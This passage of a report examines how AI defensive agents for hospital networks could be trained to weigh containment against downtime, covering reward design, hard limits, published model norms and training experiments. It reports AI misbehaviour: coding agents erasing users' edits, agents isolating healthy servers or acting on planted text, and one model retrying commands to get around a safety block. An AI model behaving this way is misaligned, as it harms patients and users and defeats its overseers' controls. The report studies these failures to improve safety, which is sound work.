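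Mujtaba and colleagues found that the switch adds little to the agent's losses when nobody attacks the protected servers. When the attacker targeted only other machines on the 16-host network, the agent lost 724 points with the switch set to protect availability and 729 without it. The switch added much more to the agent's losses when the attacker targeted the protected servers. The table gives the points lost per episode, with an index of the attacker's damage to the protected servers in brackets. For the ordinary trained agent, the index is about 0.6 throughout.

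| Hosts | Agent that only watches | Ordinary trained agent | Adaptive switch, for availability | Bonus for availability during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,199 | 588 | 1,842 (0.08) | 1,146 (0.01) |
| 31 | 5,483 | 1,054 | 5,353 (0.08) | 2,513 (0.02) |
| 46 | 8,343 | 2,102 | 11,206 (0.08) | 2,974 (0.48) |
| 61 | 9,248 | 2,358 | 17,074 (0.08) | 2,938 (0.61) |

The training bonus was better on both measures in the two smaller networks, though it fades on large ones. The switch protected the servers in networks of every size, but with 46 and 61 hosts, the rest of the network did worse than under an agent that only watched. The agent can lose at most one point per turn for restoring machines, or 500 points in the longest episodes, so nearly all of the 17,074 points lost came from what the attacker did elsewhere. At that scale there were twelve protected servers, and the agent could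 act on only one machine per turn.

Mujtaba and colleagues also report an alignment score, the share of turns on which the agent chose an action that served the priority. It stayed near 50% for an equal mix at every network size. An agent that follows the priority policy half the time will score about 50% almost by construction, so the damage index is better evidence.

The availability score has a more serious flaw for a hospital, because it subtracts nothing for downtime that the defender causes. It rewards the agent for preventing or resolving an attacker's effect on a server, and restoring a compromised server counts as resolving it. An agent that kept rebuilding a records server as the attacker kept returning would score well on availability while clinicians waited for access. Only the base reward penalises restoration, by one point each time. A better score would count the turns on which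 users could reach the server, regardless of whether the attacker or the defender had taken it down.

### Penalties and hard limits

Mixing policies makes an action less likely but doesn't forbid it. Suppose the trained policy has a 4% chance of restoring the ward server each turn and the priority policy never restores it. An equal mix still has a 2% chance per turn, or about a 64% chance of at least one restoration over 50 turns. A penalty doesn't forbid the action either, because a large enough expected loss from an attack will outweigh it.

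Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on downtime instead of a fixed penalty. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected downtime is at most d. A common method subtracts λ × downtime from the reward and adjusts λ during training, much as Overman and Bayati's method adjusts its penalty weight.

The hospital then has to say how much downtime it can accept. Its staff can probably judge that better than how many points each minute of downtime is worth. The limit should count only downtime that the agent causes, because otherwise an attack could make the limit impossible to meet.

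A limit on average downtime can still allow rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati's target can. If 98 incidents in 100 cause no downtime on the ward and the other two cause five hours each, the average is only six minutes, but the average over the worst five is two hours. Statisticians call the second figure conditional value at risk, and a hospital could limit that instead. Bates and colleagues used this measure to evaluate trained agents, but left training under such a limit to future work.

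The strictest option is a mask, which removes an action from the agent's choices. Masks are common in these simulators, though mainly to speed up learning or keep commands valid. H-MARL Expert has one that blocks new commands while an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched it off in a trained agent, the agent lost 146 more points per episode, all from penalties for Restore commands that the simulator discarded. The agent had never learned to wait, because the mask had always blocked commands while it was busy. A hospital that trains an agent with a mask must therefore keep the same mask in the live system, and can't treat good behaviour in training as evidence that the agent would behave well without it.

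For the ward server, a mask suits actions such as wiping the only copy of the records, while a limit suits total downtime.

### From the simulator to a real network

Small changes in a simulator can greatly affect an agent's results. In Yawning Titan, the agents with the simpler reward let the attacker hold an average of 0.9 machines when the attacker always moved first, but 6.9 when Bates and colleagues randomised who moved first. Real attackers don't take turns. In CAGE 4, both leading agents lost about six times as many points when Rice and colleagues made the scripted attacker more aggressive. Results also depend on how an agent picks actions from its policy. KEEP lost 187 points when it drew actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, but 552 when it always took the most probable one.

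Differences in network size may be easier to handle. Sandoval and colleagues represented the network as a graph of machines and connections instead of a fixed list. Their agents did about as well on networks of other sizes as agents trained specifically for those networks. However, all the networks had the same arrangement of subnets, and two hospitals might arrange theirs differently.

Rice and colleagues know of no response policy learned by reinforcement learning that runs in production, and say that almost all the evidence comes from simulators and small emulated testbeds. An emulated network runs real software on virtual machines, so researchers can use it to test whether commands work and how long they take. Hammar and Stadler tested their stopping policies on an emulated network of 31 components, but the clients were programs, so the test shows little about how an outage affects people.

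A hospital could fill part of that gap by recording what happens when it takes servers offline for planned maintenance: which tasks fail, for whom, and how quickly delays build up. Developers could then give the simulated users in a CAGE 4-style network matching needs, so that the agent receives a far larger penalty when a nurse can't open a medication record at 2 a.m. than when an office worker can't open a spreadsheet. Maintenance usually happens at quiet times, so these figures would understate the harm of an outage during a busy shift.

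## How are language models trained to hold back?

Developers write down how a model should behave, train it on examples of that behaviour, and reward careful behaviour in simulated tasks. Coding agents trained this way destroy less of their users' work. It is unclear how far that care would extend to a hospital's network. In one small attempt, training a model on security incidents did not clearly make it more restrained.

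### What the written norms require

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how it intends its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told them to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to keep each action proportionate to the objective. Models should prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users and other people. They should prefer an action they can reverse themselves to one that the user would have to reverse. On a network, an agent following this rule would prefer a restriction it can lift itself to disabling an account that only the help desk can restore. Before an irreversible step, the model should take precautions such as backing up the current state or doing a trial run.

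The same version required an agreed "scope of autonomy" that sets out what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The model must stay within this scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warned against making the scope so narrow that users get into the habit of approving everything.

A hospital could use such a scope to let an agent isolate office laptops overnight, up to 60 units of damage in total. But two of the document's defaults suit office work better than defence. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new one, and a model whose highest-level principles conflict should do nothing. A defensive agent would need to fall back on a narrow restriction instead.

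OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and noticed that OpenAI had lowered the rule on side effects from root level, which no developer or user can override, to user level, which either can override explicitly.

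The practical change may be small, since users could already agree to more side effects when they set the scope. A hospital also needs to be able to authorise disruption. The worry is that some people can waive a rule that protects others. A security vendor could instruct its agent to contain threats regardless of disruption, and the patients who depend on the ward server would have no say.

One related rule that remains at root level requires models to treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. This is a sensible response to models that take risks because they think nothing is real. The exception is a weakness because people can mistakenly tell a model that the effects aren't real, as Anthropic did in its hacking exercises.

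Anthropic's equivalent document, which it uses in training, is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith). It gives the highest priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. If someone with the proper authority tells Claude to stop an action, it should not resist, however confident it is. So if a hospital manager orders the agent to reconnect the ward server, it should comply even if it thinks an attack is 95% likely. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. A hospital that buys a specialised security model should therefore ask which norms the developer used.

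### Judgment or fixed rules?

Askell and Carlsmith set out the case for giving a model rules and the case for relying on its judgment. Clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, they don't depend on its good sense, and people can easily tell when it breaks one. But no set of rules covers every situation, and following a rule rigidly can defeat its purpose. A model that uses judgment can adapt to new situations, but its behaviour is harder to predict and evaluate. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, combined with a few firm rules, and tries to explain the reasons for those rules.

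In the approved file migration described earlier, a rule to isolate any server that renames files in bulk would take a healthy server offline. A model that understands why bulk renaming is suspicious could use its judgment and check whether anyone had planned it, even if no rule mentioned migrations.

The case for fixed rules is strongest on the ward server. Askell and Carlsmith think rules make most sense when errors would be very serious, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. All three conditions hold there, because isolating the server can harm patients, the models tested in OpenSec were too quick to contain, and attackers can plant evidence. Even by Anthropic's reasoning, an agent should need a person's approval to isolate the ward server completely. It could still use its judgment on laptops and in choosing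 among narrow measures.

Askell and Carlsmith also argue that unexplained rules can teach a model the wrong lesson. If a developer trains a model to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that isn't in the person's interest, the model may come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. A defensive agent trained to always ask before acting could likewise send analysts dozens of trivial requests so that someone else is responsible for the outcome.

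Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as rules for action and the constitution as a description of good character, and thinks the October update widened the difference. But OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also emphasises judgment in cases that instructions don't address. Both companies now want a model that can handle unexpected situations within firm limits, and they differ more in how much they write down as rules.

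### Protecting a user's edits

OpenAI's training of its coding agents shows how a developer can turn a norm about irreversible actions into a reward. Its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes that the user had made during the task. A model might, for example, reset the code to an earlier version and erase the user's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the remedy, which works roughly as follows:

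1. The model starts a programming task.
2. A simulated user edits the same code in ways that conflict with the model's work.
3. The model continues until it finishes the task.
4. The model earns a reward if it has not reverted the user's edits.
5. The training program adjusts the model to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

OpenAI built a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. Mowshowitz reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the score rose from 66% to 76% and then to 88% with GPT-5.3-Codex, which he notes still leaves a 12% failure rate. If that rate applied in ordinary use, an agent that met five such situations would have about a 47% chance of mishandling at least one.

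These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the simulated user. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, so it was not new in GPT-5.3-Codex. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program that tell the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. To measure the effect of the training alone, OpenAI would have to compare two otherwise identical models, one with the training and one without.

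The lesson is also wrong for a defender if the model learns it too broadly. An agent that had learned to leave other people's changes alone would leave in place the accounts an intruder added, the firewall rules he changed and the programs he installed to keep his access after a reboot. A coding agent can usually assume that the other person editing the files is the user, but a defensive agent has to work out who made each change before it knows whether to protect it or remove it.

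### Training on principles and on when to ask

OpenAI also used broader methods for GPT-6 Astra. It trained the model on a large and varied set of examples of how the Model Spec's principles apply in real situations, and taught it to think through particular difficulties, such as what common sense requires when it acts as an agent. During training on other tasks, OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arose. Astra came out in September 2026, so the examples presumably reflected a version of the Spec in which the rule on side effects was still at root level.

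OpenAI also trained Astra to follow the written approval policy described earlier, which is included in the agent's instructions. Training teaches the model to follow such a policy, and the policy can list the actions that matter in a particular workplace. A hospital could try a policy that lists its critical servers, but OpenAI tested Astra on office applications, so the results don't show how well it would follow that policy.

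Training may matter more than the policy. In OpenAI's office tests, Astra without the policy did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol with it. Astra differs from Sol in many other ways, so its training on the Spec may explain only part of the difference in results.

Published norms also describe how a developer wants a model to behave, and the model does not always comply. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on the company's own measure of compliance with its Model Spec. That score is respectable for a chatbot, where many failures are minor, but it would be poor for an agent that can disconnect a hospital ward.

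### A small attempt in incident response

Barnes also tried to train restraint directly. He trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, in OpenSec on a single graphics processor. The reward had four parts: identifying the attack correctly, containing the right targets, not acting on planted text, and finishing in few steps.

He used GDPO, a method that compares a group of attempts with each other and makes the better ones more likely. GDPO rescales each of the four parts separately before adding them together. Otherwise, quite different attempts could end up with the same total, and the part that varies most could outweigh the others.

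| Share of episodes | Trained Qwen3-4B | Claude Sonnet 4.5, not trained in OpenSec |
|---|---|---|
| Any containment | 75% | 62.5% |
| A false containment | 70% | 45% |
| A correct containment | 47.5% | Not reported |
| An action based on planted text | 37.5% | 0–20%, depending on the type of text |
| Report submitted | 25% | Not reported |

The trained model, Qwen3-4B, made a false containment in about 93% of the episodes in which it acted, compared with 72% for Sonnet 4.5. Barnes concludes that the training changed the model's behaviour but did not clearly improve its calibration. Even this conclusion is hard to judge, because he compares the trained model with a much stronger one, not with Qwen3-4B before training. The training may have greatly improved a very poor model, or it may have made the model worse.

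The experiment is weak evidence that restraint is hard to train, because the model was small and the simulator had only 160 training scenarios. OpenSec's reward is also so permissive that even a model that learned it perfectly would isolate the ward server too readily.

Barnes suggests three improvements: first training the model on examples of successful investigations, introducing harder incidents gradually, and requiring explicit checks before containment. He describes a penalty for missed attacks as a natural next stage once a model can choose the right targets.

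### Does restraint carry over to new situations?

No developer can include every hospital system in training, so a defensive agent's restraint has to generalise to systems it has not seen. Two Anthropic publications seem to reach different conclusions about how well restraint generalises.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports more hopeful results. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehaviour on a test made of fictional dilemmas. Advising someone is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself, so the training generalised. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

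Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in a December 2026 statement of the team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The findings of Kutasov and colleagues are compatible with Lindsey's statement. Their training on test-like cases generalised poorly, but they also show that broad training can carry over, and Lindsey's statement is about how often it does. His assessment is more worrying for the constitution's approach than for narrow drills, because shaping a model's character is supposed to be the method that generalises. It is a general judgment, whereas *Teaching Claude Why* reports controlled comparisons. A developer of defensive agents should probably explain the reasons for restraint in training, but should not assume that this has worked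 until the agent has shown restraint on unfamiliar systems.

OpenAI also has some evidence from Astra, including several tests it built only after training was complete. In one, a second model blocked an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, and Astra never did. In the hacking exercise with planted bait, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs, while Astra left it alone. OpenAI had not created training tasks of this kind, though it had penalised cheating elsewhere.

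This suggests that Astra learned something broader than a list of forbidden commands. But all of these tests measure whether a model stays within a limit, so a defensive agent that did nothing would pass them. They don't show whether a model has learned to weigh the harm from acting against the harm from waiting.

### From files to hospital wards

Some precautions that coding agents learn should be useful in a hospital because they are much the same there. These include checking that a machine is the one the user named, saving a copy before a destructive step, and stopping when access is denied.

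Deleting a file does immediate damage that a model can see. Isolating a server deletes nothing, but the harm builds up over time among people the model can't observe, so a model that has learned to protect data might treat isolation as safe. Sol's results with the approval policy may be a sign of this, since the policy eliminated destructive actions but not service disruption.

Leaving things alone is usually safe for a coding agent, but not for a defender during a ransomware attack. Training that rewards a model only for preserving things could make it too slow to act, and no test of coding behaviour would reveal this.

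Training a model to handle files carefully is thus likely to help it carry out actions safely, but to help much less with deciding whether to act. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on file tasks, giving the same simulated incidents to that copy and one without the training, and comparing their false containments and missed attacks.

### A proposal for training defenders

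The design below is a proposal based on the problems above. It has three main parts: matched cases, rewards for finding evidence, and a penalty for missed attacks.

The matched cases extend the paired tests described earlier to other details that can change the right decision.

| Detail that changes | Case for acting | Case for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | A 9% alert on an office laptop | The same alert on the ward server |
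| What staff already know | A ward server alert when an intruder has reached one host in ten | The same alert on a quiet network |
| The schedule | Bulk file renaming with no planned change | The same renaming during an approved migration |
| The approval | An approval that names this server | An approval that names a server with a similar name |
| The author of a change | A remote-access program that an intruder installed | The same program, installed by the IT department |

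Without the second pair, the ward server would appear only in cases that call for restraint, and the model could learn the shortcut of never isolating anything with "ward" in its name. The model also needs milder options, such as restricting connections or calling the ward, so that it can learn when they are better than isolation.

Many of the pairs should be hard. Mowshowitz complains that the new examples in the Model Spec often have obvious answers, so they don't teach what to do in difficult cases. An example with a 55% chance of an attack on the ward server is more instructive than one with a 1% chance. Analysts and clinicians could write and explain the answers together, and the developer could train the model on these before any reinforcement learning. That would follow both Barnes's suggestion and the finding that explanations can help a model generalise.

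#### Rewarding useful evidence

A fixed bonus for looking something up would teach the model to make pointless searches. Instead, the model could estimate the probability of an attack before it acts, and lose points equal to the square of its error, known as the Brier score. If it outputs a probability of 9%, it loses 0.91², or 0.83 points, when the alert is real and 0.09², or 0.008 points, when the alert is false.

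After the 9% alert, an honest model loses about 0.082 points on average. If it first consults a second detector that is equally good and makes independent errors, its average loss falls to about 0.009, because its estimate moves to about 91% if the second detector also raises an alert and to 0.1% if it doesn't. Consulting the same detector again adds no information, so it doesn't improve the score. The model therefore gains only from evidence that makes its estimate more accurate. The developer should still penalise it for the time each search takes.

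#### Penalising missed attacks

A model that loses points for false containment and nothing else will learn to do nothing. But adding a penalty for missed attacks can make it too hasty. Let b be the reward for a correct containment, m the penalty for a missed attack and f the penalty for a false containment. Containment gives the higher expected reward when

p > f / (f + b + m)

| b | m | f | Contains when p is above |
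|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Never |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 60% |

The second row shows OpenSec's reward, ignoring the penalty for each step. If Barnes added a one-point penalty for missed attacks and changed nothing else, the threshold would fall to 20%. To reach the ward server's 60%, he would also have to raise the penalty for false containment to 3 points. The laptop's 1% would need a false containment penalty of only about 0.02 points.

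Subtracting the harm itself would be simpler. The model would lose 60 points for isolating the ward server, 1 for isolating the laptop and 100 for an attack it fails to stop, which gives the right threshold for each machine. If the harm built up minute by minute, the model would also have a reason to reconnect the server after a false alarm.

A common step in training could undo all this. Many programs have a model attempt the same incident several times, subtract the average score from each result, and divide by how widely the scores vary. For example, nine of 100 identical alerts on a laptop might be real. Isolating the laptop scores 99 points more than leaving it connected in each real case, a total of 891, and 1 point less in each false one, a total of 91, so the model should learn to isolate. Dividing by the spread makes the preference equally strong in every incident. The 91 cases against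 isolation then outweigh the nine in favour, and the model learns to leave the laptop connected. The threshold for isolating any machine becomes a 50% chance that the alert is real. Developers can avoid this by subtracting the average without dividing by the spread.

#### Getting the proportions right

If half the training incidents are real attacks, the model will learn to overestimate how likely an attack is. The detector whose alerts are right 9% of the time would be right 99% of the time if half of all hosts were compromised, so a model trained on that mix would isolate ward servers far too often in a real hospital. Using realistic proportions would require a great many uneventful episodes, but these take fairly little compute to simulate. Alternatively, the developer could vary the proportion and give the model the figure each time, to teach it to take the rate of attacks into account.

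The simulated logs have to be realistic too. Barnes noticed that models took containment actions less often when the evidence lacked realistic details about its origin and reliability. A model that looks restrained in a crude simulator could therefore act much more freely on a real network.

Finally, the developer should exclude some kinds of system from training and test the agent on them. An agent trained on hospitals could face a simulated water plant, where the machines have unfamiliar names and an outage does a different kind of harm. The test should compare the model before training with a copy trained on the answers alone and a copy trained on the answers with reasons. If the last copy makes fewer harmful errors of both kinds at the water plant, the reasons have probably helped it to generalise. If it improves only in hospitals, operators elsewhere would have to train their own agents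 or rely on fixed limits.
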